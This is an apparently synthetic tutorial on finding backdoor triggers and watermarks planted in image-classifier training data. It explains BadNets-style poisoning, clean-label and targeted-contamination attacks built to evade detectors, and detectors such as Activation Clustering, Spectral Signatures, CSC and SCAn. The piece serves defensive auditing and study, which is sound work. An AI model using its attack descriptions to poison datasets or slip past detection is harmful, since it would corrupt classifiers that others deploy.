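# Detecting backdoor and watermark triggers in image training data before deployment

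## What is planted in a dataset and what an auditor can see

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Training adjusts the program's parameters until its outputs agree with the labels on a large set of example images, so whoever supplies the examples has some influence over what the classifier does. A supplier can use that influence to plant a mark, a small pattern that appears in some of the images and that training links to one class. Backdoor detection in training data means trying to find such marks before anyone deploys a classifier trained on the data.

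In the standard example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 images of United States traffic signs. They superimposed a sticker on copies of the stop-sign images, labelled the copies as speed limits and added them to the training data. They tried three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), each roughly the size of a Post-it note. The resulting classifiers labelled more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the classifier labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

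The sticker is a trigger, a pattern in an image that makes a trained classifier output a class chosen by whoever planted it. That class, here the speed limit, is the target class. The backdoor is the learned link between the trigger and the target class, and it leaves the classifier's behaviour on ordinary images unchanged. A poisoned image is a training image that somebody has altered, relabelled or both to plant a backdoor. Gu and colleagues gave their attacker control of the training as well as the data. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) recast the stop-sign case as an attack through data alone, in which the adversary can change a fraction of the images and labels but not the training process or the final model.

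### Why test accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on held-out images. Those images don't carry the trigger sticker, so they don't activate the backdoor. On clean images, Gu and colleagues' unpoisoned traffic-sign classifier averaged 90.0%, while the classifiers trained on poisoned data averaged 89.3% (yellow square), 87.1% (bomb) and 90.2% (flower). Accuracy on individual classes can reveal more, as the bomb backdoor lowered accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%. But noticing that drop requires a second classifier trained on a clean copy of the same data, and an auditor who had a clean copy would not need to search the poisoned one.

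Holding out part of the suspect data as a test set does not help either, because the test set then includes poisoned images with false labels. The backdoored classifier reproduces those labels, and its predictions count as correct.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, ran a control experiment for a new detector on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They deleted randomly chosen images from poisoned versions of the set and retrained. The classifiers reached a mean accuracy of 94.58%, against 94.97% for training on the original clean data, and the triggers still worked 93.56% of the time. All or nearly all of these classifiers would have passed an accuracy test. By contrast, ordinary performance figures usually do reveal the damage from what NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, calls availability poisoning, where the attacker wants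 to ruin the model as a whole.

### Three origins of a mark

Both attackers and dataset owners plant marks in training data. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, consider an owner who releases images for academic use and later suspects a company of training a commercial product on them. They propose that the owner poison the dataset before release, using the same techniques as attackers, and afterwards check the company's model for the backdoor. The watermark should barely affect accuracy, produce a distinctive behaviour, and escape the notice of people who use the data. A well-made watermark is therefore designed, like an attack, to get past inspection.

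The third source is accident. If most pictures of one class come from a single website that prints its logo in the corner, the logo becomes correlated with the label even though nobody planted it. Public datasets do contain such marks. A class-specific watermark is a visible or faint mark, planted or accidental, that appears mostly in the images of one class. It is a kind of spurious feature, which is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not part of what the label means.

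It is hard to say how often attackers poison image datasets in practice. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, and the incidents it lists involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service.

### What training does with a mark

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function φ:

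a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

The first layer takes the image as a list of pixel values. The numbers that a layer computes for an image are called the network's internal features, or activations. In ResNet-18, a network common in this research, the last stage before classification produces 512 features, which are the coordinates of the image in a 512-dimensional feature space. Each class has its own list of 512 weights. For each class, the network multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the products, then outputs the class with the highest sum.

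Training sets all these weights using only pixels and labels. If a pattern occurs mostly in images with one label, weights that respond to it reduce the training error. This happens whether the pattern came from an attacker, an owner or a website's logo, because nothing in the data records its origin. Gu and colleagues saw this in one of their traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present.

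*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) points out that traditional image watermarks leave no usable trace in a trained network, because learning ignores whatever does not help to decide the class. Marks matter only if they carry information about the label, so a copyright notice spread evenly over all classes is harmless in this respect.

Some features act as triggers even though nobody tampered with the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, treat the trigger as one more feature of the dataset. They note that pasting a small tennis ball into another picture can be enough to produce the "tennis ball" class in ImageNet, a large photo collection. They also planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels, and a hat on another subject then pushed the classifier towards "cat". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities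 in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports small patches that work as triggers in networks downloaded from public sources and trained on clean data. A trigger-like response alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone planted a trigger.

### The owner's test and its key

A dataset owner can test a suspect model easily because the owner knows the mark. In Li and colleagues' test, the owner takes 100 test images from classes other than the target class and adds the mark to a copy of each. The owner runs both versions through the suspect model and records the probability it assigns to the target class. The owner then uses a paired t-test to check whether this probability is higher for the marked versions by more than a set margin, which was 0.2 in their experiments. If the model returns only labels, the owner uses a Wilcoxon test on the labels instead.

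On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, a line as the mark and a tenth of the training images watermarked, the average difference in probability was 0.98. The p-value, which is the chance of so large a result if the model did not react to the mark, was about 10^−87. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in all their image experiments. The watermark need not even work well. Li and colleagues prove that the test succeeds whenever

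√(m − 1) · (W − β − τ) > t · √(W − W²)

where m is the number of test images, W the share of marked images that the model puts in the target class, β an upper limit on the probability it gives that class for unmarked images, τ the margin and t the cut-off of the t-distribution. With 100 images, β at 0.05 and the customary 5% significance level, a W of about one third is enough.

All this depends on knowing the owner's secret pattern. When Li and colleagues tested the same watermarked model with a different pattern, the difference shrank to about 0.0001 and the p-value was 1. Someone trying patterns at random would conclude that the model is clean. *X-Mark* (2026) still applies the paired test to watermarks in medical images, and *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024), which is about counterfeit watermarks, describes the same pair of tests.

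Other schemes use a secret direction in feature space as the mark. Sablayrolles and colleagues draw a random direction for each class and alter the pixels of that class's images, almost invisibly and without changing labels, so that their features shift along it. Training on these images moves the network's class weights toward the same direction. For a network that never saw the marked data, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the secret direction averages zero with variance 1/d in d dimensions, so in 512 dimensions chance values stay around 0.04. A test for this alignment reached p-values below 10^−4 with only 1% of the training images marked. Sablayrolles and colleagues concede that a statistical analysis of the feature space might expose the mark without the key, and an auditor who lacks the key has to rely on that possibility.

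Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, apply a key directly to the images, without a trained model. The key is a list of numbers, one per pixel value. Authorised users multiply each number by the matching pixel value, add up the products and compare the sum with a threshold. The detection fails for everyone else. The owner uses the watermark to let licensed users know that the data has been poisoned to deter unlicensed training.

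### False labels and true labels

The stop-sign attack is dirty-label poisoning, in which the poisoned images carry a false label. A person who sees a stop sign in the speed-limit folder can tell that it is mislabelled. In clean-label poisoning, the images keep their true label and the attacker alters only their content. NIST regards clean-label poisoning as the more realistic threat, since an outsider who contributes data often doesn't control the labels.

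Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, planted a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier. They laid a faint wave pattern over training images of the 50 km/h speed-limit sign and kept the correct labels. When they later laid the pattern over other signs, at 1.5 times the strength used in training, the network classified several of them as 50 signs with fairly high probability. Other speed-limit signs were the easiest to make it misclassify.

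In a clean-label attack, the genuine content of a picture already predicts its label, so the model gains less from learning the mark. NIST notes that these attacks typically need more poisoned images than attacks that change labels. Yang and colleagues encountered this difficulty when they assembled attacks to test their detector. Four clean-label methods worked on CIFAR-10, but three of them failed to reach an 80% success rate in the configurations tried on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes.

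Two percentages describe how much of a dataset an attacker has altered, and confusing them makes results look better or worse than they are. The poisoning rate is the percentage of the whole training set that is poisoned. Within-class contamination is the percentage of images labelled with the target class that are poisoned, and methods that examine one class at a time depend on this figure. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images each, so a clean-label attack on 500 images has a poisoning rate of 1% and a contamination of 10%. If the 500 images instead come from other classes and are falsely labelled, the target class grows to 5,500 images and the contamination is about 9%. The gap is wider with a hundred classes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one clean-label attack on CIFAR-100 had a poisoning rate of 0.1% and a contamination of 10%.

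### The auditor's position

An auditor in this setting holds the complete dataset, images and labels, and may train any classifier on it in any way. The owner in the ownership test has far less access and can reach the suspect model only through an interface. But the auditor lacks the knowledge that makes the owner's test easy. According to Yang and colleagues, the defender does not know the trigger, the target class, the type of attack, the poisoning rate, or whether anybody poisoned the data at all.

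Researchers also make different assumptions about the auditor and the attacker. Chen and colleagues assume the auditor has no trusted data, while Yang and colleagues assume a clean reference set, a small set of images known to be unpoisoned, which is used to calibrate the detector. Their default is 30 images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Someone has to verify that those images are clean, which may be the hard part for data scraped from the web. Yang and colleagues also assume the attacker has a single target class, while Chen and colleagues allow for several backdoors.

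Since the auditor may train on the data, a natural approach is to train the classifier and then examine its internal features class by class. The auditor can search for clusters among the points of a class, or draw relevance maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's output. The auditor can also look for concepts, which are directions, clusters or units in the internal features that respond to one recognisable visual pattern, and join them into a concept graph whose edges represent how strongly one concept contributes to another or to a class.

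### Counting hits and errors

Most published detectors flag individual images, and four counts describe how well they do. The table gives these counts for one of Yang and colleagues' results, on CIFAR-10 with a small patch as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 1%. The counts are calculated from their published rates and rounded to whole images.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 491 | 505 | 996 |
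| Not flagged | 9 | 48,995 | 49,004 |
| Total | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned images that the detector flags, here 491 of 500, or 98.2%. The remaining 1.8% is the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags, 505 of 49,500, or 1.02%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned, 491 of 996, or 49%.

So a detector with excellent true-positive and false-positive rates is wrong on half the images it flags, because clean images outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1. If only 0.1% of images were poisoned, the same detector's precision would drop to about 9%.

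## The view that poisoned images form a cluster of their own

A classifier with the stop-sign backdoor labels both genuine speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs in the training data as "speed limit". According to Chen and colleagues, the network reaches that label for different reasons in the two cases. On a genuine sign, it detects features that training has linked to speed limits, whereas on a stickered stop sign, it detects the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. The two kinds of image should therefore produce different activations inside the network. An auditor could find the poisoned images by looking for clusters, which are groups of activations that lie closer to one another than to the rest.

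Chen and colleagues plotted activations from the last hidden layer, which feed directly into the class scores. They made three-dimensional plots for three poisoned classes, one each of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In each plot, the poisoned and genuine examples formed two distinct groups. An unpoisoned class of film reviews did not split in this way.

Two detectors from 2018, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, turned this observation into working methods, and most later papers use them as baselines. Their original results were close to perfect, but those results came from small images with simple triggers, and later attacks produced much higher miss rates.

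### How Activation Clustering works

Chen and colleagues' method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted dataset in the usual way.
2. Run every training image through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the records by class.
4. Reduce each record to 10 numbers.
5. Split each class into two clusters.
6. Decide, for each class, whether one of the clusters consists of poisoned images.

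The algorithm sorts images by the class the network outputs, which usually matches the label for training images. It uses only the last hidden layer because earlier layers respond to low-level patterns, such as edges, that may only add noise. On the digits, detection improved when Chen and colleagues left out the earlier layers.

The reduction in step 4 is necessary because near and far points become hard to tell apart as the number of dimensions grows. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which re-expresses the data as a few statistically independent signals. This worked better than the more familiar principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Reducing the data to 6 or 14 numbers instead of 10 gave roughly the same results.

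They used 2-means clustering for the split. This method starts with two provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Three other clustering methods were slower or less accurate.

2-means divides every class in two, whether or not it contains poison, so the split alone is not evidence of an attack. The method therefore depends on step 6, for which Chen and colleagues propose three tests.

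The first is exclusionary reclassification. The auditor removes a cluster from the dataset, trains a new network on what remains, and uses it to classify the removed images. If the images are genuine, the new network should mostly agree with their labels. If they are stickered stop signs, it should mostly call them stop signs, because it has never learned the backdoor. The score is the ratio

l / p

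where l is the number of removed images that the new network assigns to their own label, and p is the number that it assigns to the most common other class. A ratio below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned. In one poisoned class of digits, the new network agreed with the label for 1% of the removed images and assigned 90% to the digit they had come from, which gives a ratio of about 0.01.

The second test compares the sizes of the two clusters. In a clean class, 2-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, whereas in a poisoned class the smaller cluster should contain about as many images as the attacker poisoned. An auditor who believes that an attacker could have poisoned at most, for example, 20% of a class can flag any cluster below that size. This test is fast, but it depends on the auditor's guess about that limit.

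The third test is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the images in the other cluster. The image's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Each image's score ranges from −1 to 1, and the class's silhouette score is the average over its images. A score of 0.2 means that an image's own cluster is about 20% closer to it, on average, than the other cluster is. If the class's score is high, the auditor concludes that the class really has two parts and treats the smaller one as poisoned. This assumes that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class.

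### The three tests on ten classes

Chen and colleagues applied the tests to ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. Contamination was 15% in the digit classes and the speed-limit class, 30% in the warning signs and about 10% in the film reviews. The table gives the silhouette scores and the share of the class that fell into the smaller cluster.

| Class | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean |
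|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 15% | 47% |
| Digit 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 15% | 42% |
| Digit 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 15% | 43% |
| Digit 3 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 15% | 44% |
| Digit 4 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 15% | 30% |
| Digit 5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 15% | 37% |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 0.15 | 0.11 | 15% | 30% |
| Speed-limit signs | 0.13 | 0.11 | 15% | 37% |
| Warning signs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 29% | 45% |
| Negative film reviews | 0.30 | 0.07 | 9% | 44% |

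If an auditor flags every class with a silhouette score of 0.10 or more, they catch nine of the ten poisoned classes and miss the warning signs, which score 0.09. They also flag three clean classes, each with a score of 0.11. With a threshold of 0.15, the auditor flags no clean classes but misses three poisoned ones: digit 2, the speed-limit signs and the warning signs. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 and concede that it may not always be right.

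No threshold sorts all twenty cases correctly, because the warning signs score 0.09 both with and without poison. A clean reference set would help with the other classes by giving the auditor the normal score for each one, but the warning signs would still show no difference at two decimal places.

The scores are also low in absolute terms. By a common rule of thumb, an average silhouette above 0.5 is reasonable evidence of clusters and one from 0.25 to 0.5 is weak evidence. Only two of the poisoned classes exceed 0.25. Yet the poisoned version of digit 2, which scored 0.10, split into parts of 15% and 85%, matching its contamination rate. 2-means can therefore separate the poison well even when the silhouette score gives little sign of clusters.

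Cluster size works somewhat better. If the auditor flags clusters smaller than 20% of the class, the test catches nine of the ten poisoned classes and flags no clean ones. It misses the warning-sign class, whose smaller cluster holds 29% of the images. A limit of 35% catches all ten but also flags two clean classes that split 30 to 70. A limit of 30% would sort every class correctly, with one percentage point to spare, but the auditor would have to know which classes were poisoned to choose it.

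Reclassification separated the poisoned classes from the clean ones by a wide margin. The highest ratio for a poisoned class was 0.13 and the lowest for a clean class was 3.54, so the recommended threshold of 1 classifies all twenty correctly. Chen and colleagues consider it the best of the three tests, although the auditor has to train at least one more network to use it.

An auditor can also look at the flagged images. Chen and colleagues suggest arranging small copies of a cluster's images in a mosaic, or averaging them into one picture. The mosaic of one cluster from the speed-limit class clearly showed stop signs with a Post-it note. This shows the auditor what the trigger looks like, which none of the numerical tests can do.

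### The original results on digits and traffic signs

For the digits, Chen and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images in ten classes. The trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom-right corner. They relabelled each poisoned image as the next digit, so a 0 became a 1 and a 9 became a 0.

With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the activations correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, less than the roughly 90% that flagging no images would achieve. The F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was 15.8% for raw pixels, and flagging a random half of every class would give about 17%. With 33% of the data poisoned, the accuracy of clustering raw pixels rose to 90.8%, still well below that of clustering activations.

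The comparison supports this view's central claim. The trigger is in the pixels but accounts for little of the variation between handwritten digits. Training amplifies the trigger because it predicts the label.

For the traffic-sign test, Chen and colleagues cut signs out of video taken from a moving car and sorted them into five classes. They then repeated the stop-sign attack, using an image resembling a Post-it note as the sticker. The method identified the poisoned images without error at contamination rates of 15% and 33%. They could not test it at 10% or below because that was too little poison to create a working backdoor in this network.

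Many classes already contain different kinds of picture, such as sports cars and vans, and 2-means might separate those kinds and ignore the poison. Chen and colleagues tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoning it with images of the digit 6. Accuracy was 99.93%, and it was 99.9% when the poison came from 4s, 5s and 6s together. They also tested the warning signs, a class that includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights. When they poisoned it with both stop signs and speed limits, the split was perfect.

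Their explanation is that training rewards a network for telling classes apart, but not for telling apart members of the same class. The network had to distinguish 4s from 7s, but it no longer had to distinguish 7s, 8s and 9s from one another once they shared a label. A poisoned 4 still looks mostly like a 4, so its activations stay close to those of genuine 4s. A plot of the merged class fits this explanation. The poisoned images lay together near the genuine 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from one another.

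But the explanation applies only to dirty-label poisoning, the only kind Chen and colleagues tested. In a clean-label attack, a poisoned image labelled as a speed-limit sign really does show one, so its activations have no other class to resemble. If they still differ from those of clean speed-limit signs, the trigger alone must be the cause. Reclassification would probably pass these images as clean, because a network trained without the poisoned cluster would classify them by their genuine content, which matches their labels.

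After the auditor finds the poisoned images, the classifier still needs repair. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their true labels and continued training on those images alone. This took 14 passes over them, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset. On a mixture of clean and poisoned test images, the error rate fell from between 31% and 35% to under 2% in every class.

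### Spectral Signatures

Chen and colleagues divide a class into two groups. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) instead looks for a single direction in feature space along which the poisoned images stand out. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when some of the data is corrupt.

The method begins, as before, with a network trained on the suspect data, and it treats one class at a time. Let r_i be the list of features that the network computes for image i, and r̄ the average of these lists over the class. Subtracting r̄ from every r_i centres the class on zero. Stacking the centred lists as the rows of a table gives a matrix, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds its top right singular vector v. This vector is the direction along which the images of the class vary most. Each image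 then receives the outlier score

τ_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²

which is the square of its distance from the class average, measured along v. The auditor removes the images with the highest scores, does the same for every other class, and trains a new network on the rest.

Poisoned images score high because they lie farther from the class average than genuine images do. Suppose a class has 5,000 genuine and 500 poisoned images, and the two groups lie 11 units apart along v. The poisoned images make up one eleventh of the class, so they pull the average 1 unit away from the genuine group. A typical genuine image is then 1 unit from the average and scores 1, while a typical poisoned image is 10 units away and scores 100.

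This works only if v points roughly from one group to the other. Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average features of the clean and poisoned images, let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and let ε be the contamination of the class, which must be below one half. The method can separate the two groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

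Clean and poisoned images are "separate" here if there is a cut-off distance from the class average, measured along v, with less than a fraction ε of the clean images beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images within it.

The condition follows from the two sources of variance in the combined data. Ordinary differences between images contribute at most σ² in any direction. The gap between the groups' averages adds ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖² along the line joining them. When the condition holds at 10% contamination, the gap adds at least 5.4σ², so the direction of greatest variance must lie close to that line. The steps of the proof imply that the angle between the two is at most about 35 degrees.

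Because ε appears in the denominator, the average of the poisoned images must lie further from the clean average when poison is rarer. The two averages must be about 7.7σ apart at 10% contamination and about 24.5σ apart at 1%. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants, so the method may succeed with smaller gaps. The guarantee is also fairly loose. At 10% contamination, it allows nearly a tenth of the poisoned images to go undetected and about as many clean images as poisoned ones to lie beyond the cut-off. An auditor cannot verify the condition in advance, because calculating the two averages requires knowing which images are poisoned.

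### What Spectral Signatures removed from CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, reading the features from a layer near the end of the network. The triggers were a single coloured pixel, a small X or a small L. In each experiment they copied images from one class, added the trigger and labelled the copies as another class, the target. They added 250 or 500 copies, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class.

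They first measured how the poison changed the target class. In a class of cats, the largest singular value, which measures variation along v, rose from 1,017 to 1,884 when they added poisoned cars. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The poison therefore added most of its variation in one direction, as the theory requires. Two simpler measures, the norm of the feature list and its projection onto a random direction, didn't separate clean from poisoned images well enough. The norms differed somewhat but overlapped heavily. Applying the method to the pixels also failed, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

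Their main results cover sixteen experiments. In nine of them, the removal step caught every poisoned image. In the worst case, it missed 57 of 250 airplanes labelled as birds, or 23%. That experiment also had the weakest backdoor before removal, with a success rate of 74.2%. In the next worst, 24 poisoned images remained, and the backdoor had worked 83.3% of the time. Where the backdoor had worked at least 95% of the time, no poisoned images remained. This fits the idea that the better the network has learned the trigger, the more it separates poisoned images from clean ones.

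After removal and retraining, the networks assigned test images with the trigger to the target class between 0% and 8.3% of the time. These rates differed by less than one percentage point from those of networks trained on clean data, even for the birds, where 57 poisoned airplanes remained in the data. A method can therefore disable a backdoor while missing many of the poisoned images, so the backdoor's success rate after cleaning doesn't show how many of them an auditor would have found.

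Like Chen and colleagues, they checked whether a mixed class would hide poisoned images. They merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets" and added poisoned cars to it. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight experiments. In eight further experiments, they put poisoned pets among the cars, and the method missed at most 6 of the poisoned images.

### The number of poisoned images as an input

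Spectral Signatures removes images from every class, whether or not the class contains poison, because it does not detect which class is the target. The auditor must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the algorithm removes one and a half times that many from each class. Setting the limit too low leaves poison in the data, while setting it high discards clean images.

Suppose an auditor of CIFAR-10 correctly assumes that at most 500 images are poisoned. The algorithm then removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. At most 500 of these are poisoned, so its precision is at most 6.7%. With the same assumption, the algorithm would also remove 7,500 images from a dataset with no poisoned images.

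That may be acceptable to someone who only wants a safe classifier and has data to spare. In Tran and colleagues' main experiments, the retrained networks reached accuracies of 92.2% to 93.0%, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data. The approach is much less useful to an auditor who has to say whether a supplier has tampered with a dataset. Activation Clustering is meant to answer that question, but its cluster-size test requires a similar guess about the attacker, and its silhouette test requires a threshold that Chen and colleagues could not set reliably.

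### The separation assumption

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) named the assumption these detectors share "latent separability". Under this assumption, the poisoned and clean images of the target class form separate clusters in a backdoored network's internal (latent) feature space, while each other class forms a single uniform cluster. A detector misses poisoned images if they don't separate from the clean ones, and it raises false alarms if a clean class splits into clusters for natural reasons.

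Qi and colleagues confirmed that poisoned and clean images separate under a varied set of published attacks. One of the two reasons they discuss is the strength of the trigger. To classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign, the network has to override everything in the picture that indicates a stop sign, so it learns a very strong response to the sticker. Clean images don't produce that response, which separates the poisoned images from them. Tran and colleagues similarly argue that a classifier's features amplify whatever is useful for classification.

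The other reason is that the network learns the trigger as a shortcut, a separate rule that doesn't use the picture's content. Recognising speed limits and recognising a sticker are then nearly unrelated tasks, so there is no particular reason for images from the two to end up in the same region of feature space.

The argument from strength applies mainly to false labels, because a poisoned image with its true label contains nothing the network has to override. The shortcut argument can also hold for clean-label attacks, provided the network learns the trigger.

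Neither account shows that separation is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues thought in 2018 that an attacker would find it hard to prevent, because the attacker would have to make the network represent poisoned images much like images of the target class without controlling its design or training. Qi and colleagues later did this by changing only the training data, and their backdoors still worked.

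### Early clusters in a detector from 2026

The assumption is still in use. *CSC* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that networks learn a trigger faster than they learn natural features. Poisoned images should therefore form an isolated cluster early in training, when the clean images have not yet separated into groups. The method, Cluster Segregation Concealment, looks for clusters during the first ten epochs (an epoch is one pass of training over the whole dataset), whereas Activation Clustering looks for them after training is complete.

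At the end of each of these epochs, the method records every training image's features from the layer before the output. It compresses them with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a simple map that keeps similar points close together, and then groups the points with DBSCAN. DBSCAN starts a cluster wherever a point has enough neighbours within a set distance, and extends the cluster through those neighbours for as long as the region remains dense. Unlike 2-means, it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and it processes all classes together.

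The largest cluster counts as clean. When describing the rule, Shi and colleagues call any other cluster suspicious if its images come from either a single class or all classes, but when describing the full algorithm, they simply call every other cluster suspicious. The method pools the suspicious clusters from all ten epochs because early training is unstable and a single epoch may give a poor result. An image that falls into a suspicious cluster even once counts as poisoned.

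The second stage removes the backdoor without discarding any images. After normal training, the method relabels all suspected images as an extra, artificial class. It then freezes the layers that compute the features and retrains only the final layer for ten more epochs. The network still recognises the trigger, but now assigns images containing it to the artificial class instead of the attacker's target.

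Shi and colleagues tested the detection stage on CIFAR-10 against ten attacks. Precision was at least 98.2% for every attack. The true positive rate was between 94.2% and 100% for nine of them and 84.6% for the tenth, which Qi and colleagues had designed to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean images. The two methods from 2018 did far worse in the same experiments, with true positive rates as low as 14.3% for Activation Clustering and 9.7% for Spectral Signatures.

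Two of the ten attacks were clean-label. The new method found 94.2% of the poisoned images in one, the wave-pattern attack of Barni, Kallas and Tondi, and 99.3% in the other, with 100% precision for both. If these results hold up elsewhere, poisoned images can separate from clean ones without false labels, and Chen and colleagues' account of activations that resemble another class explains only some cases. The trigger alone can apparently set images apart, at least early in training.

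The complete method reduced the average success rate of the ten backdoors on CIFAR-10 from 96.55% to 0.02%, while average accuracy fell from 94.66% to 94.37%. On three other datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, average success rates also fell below 0.2%. When Shi and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 to 1% for four of the attacks, the backdoors still almost never worked after treatment. Training took about 35 minutes with the method, compared with 29 minutes without any defence.

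These figures are better than those of the 2018 methods on the same attacks, but they may not carry over to other datasets. DBSCAN needs a distance within which two points count as neighbours. Shi and colleagues set it to 3 because that gave the best balance of precision and true positives on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, and the attacks they used to choose it are also among the ten in the evaluation. An auditor with an unfamiliar dataset has no known poison on which to tune this distance. The number of neighbours that DBSCAN requires mattered less, and results barely changed between 10 and 70.

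The published tests also provide little information about datasets with no poison in them. When Shi and colleagues applied the method to clean CIFAR-10 data, the classifier reached 95.69% accuracy, so the method did no visible harm, but they do not report how many images it flagged. An auditor who doesn't know whether an attack has taken place would need that count to interpret a positive result, because the simpler version of the rule could flag images in any dataset whose features form more than one cluster.

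## The view that natural variation must be modelled first

Images with the same label differ for many reasons unrelated to tampering. Photos of cats vary in pose, coat and lighting, and a network's internal features reflect some of those differences. A detector that looks for separate clusters or extreme values may therefore flag unusual clean images. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) point out in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* that clean classes also split into several clusters.

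Natural variation can also hide poison. Suppose that differences in lighting spread the clean images of a class along one direction of feature space with a standard deviation of 10, while their standard deviation along a second direction is only 1. One image in ten is poisoned, and the poisoned images lie 6 units from the clean ones along the second direction. That is a gap of six standard deviations, so the two groups barely overlap. Spectral Signatures would still rank these images by their lighting, because it scores images along the direction of greatest variance, and the total variance is 100 in the lighting direction but about 4.2 in the second. The condition that Tran and colleagues proved would require a gap of about 77 units here, because it depends on the largest variance in any direction.

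On this view, an auditor must first model how clean images vary, then look for anything that variation does not explain. The methods below differ in their definition of normal variation and in how they estimate it.

### A class identity plus shared variation

SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer) assumes that images in a clean class vary around a single centre, and that this variation is the same in every class. Tang, Wang and colleagues developed it in *Demon in the Variant* (2019), together with an attack that Activation Clustering detects poorly.

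In this targeted contamination attack (TaCT), the trigger is meant to work only on images from a chosen source class. The attacker adds the trigger to images from that class and relabels them as the target class, as in an ordinary dirty-label attack, but also adds it to "cover" images from other classes, which keep their true labels. The network then has to learn to respond to the trigger only when it appears in source-class images. Tang and colleagues tested the attack on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, with relabelled images making up 2% of the training data and cover images 0.1%. The trigger worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes. In a two-dimensional plot of the target class, the poisoned images overlapped with the clean ones, whereas an attack without cover images had produced two distinct groups.

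SCAn makes up for this by using information from the other classes. It describes the features r of an image in class t as

r = μ_t + e

where μ_t is the identity of the class, which all its images share, and e is the variation, which differs from image to image. Tang and colleagues assume that e follows the same normal distribution in every class. Their example is a smile, which changes different people's faces in much the same way, so an auditor can learn what smiling does from some people and apply it to others.

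The auditor uses a set of clean images to estimate the covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature naturally varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. The algorithm then fits each class in the suspect data twice, once with a single centre and once with two centres, μ_1 and μ_2. It finds the two centres much as 2-means does, except that it measures distances relative to natural variation, so a shift of 5 units counts for much less in a direction where clean images vary by 10 than in one where they vary by 1.

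The test statistic for class t is

J_t = Σ [ (r − μ_t)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ_t) − (r − μ_j)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ_j) ]

where the sum runs over the images of the class and μ_j is the centre of the group that the image belongs to. Each of the two terms is a squared distance in units of natural variation, so J_t is the amount by which a second centre reduces the total squared distance.

A second centre improves the fit of a clean class too, so SCAn asks whether one class improves far more than the others. It calculates

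J*_t = |J_t − median(J)| / (1.4826 · MAD)

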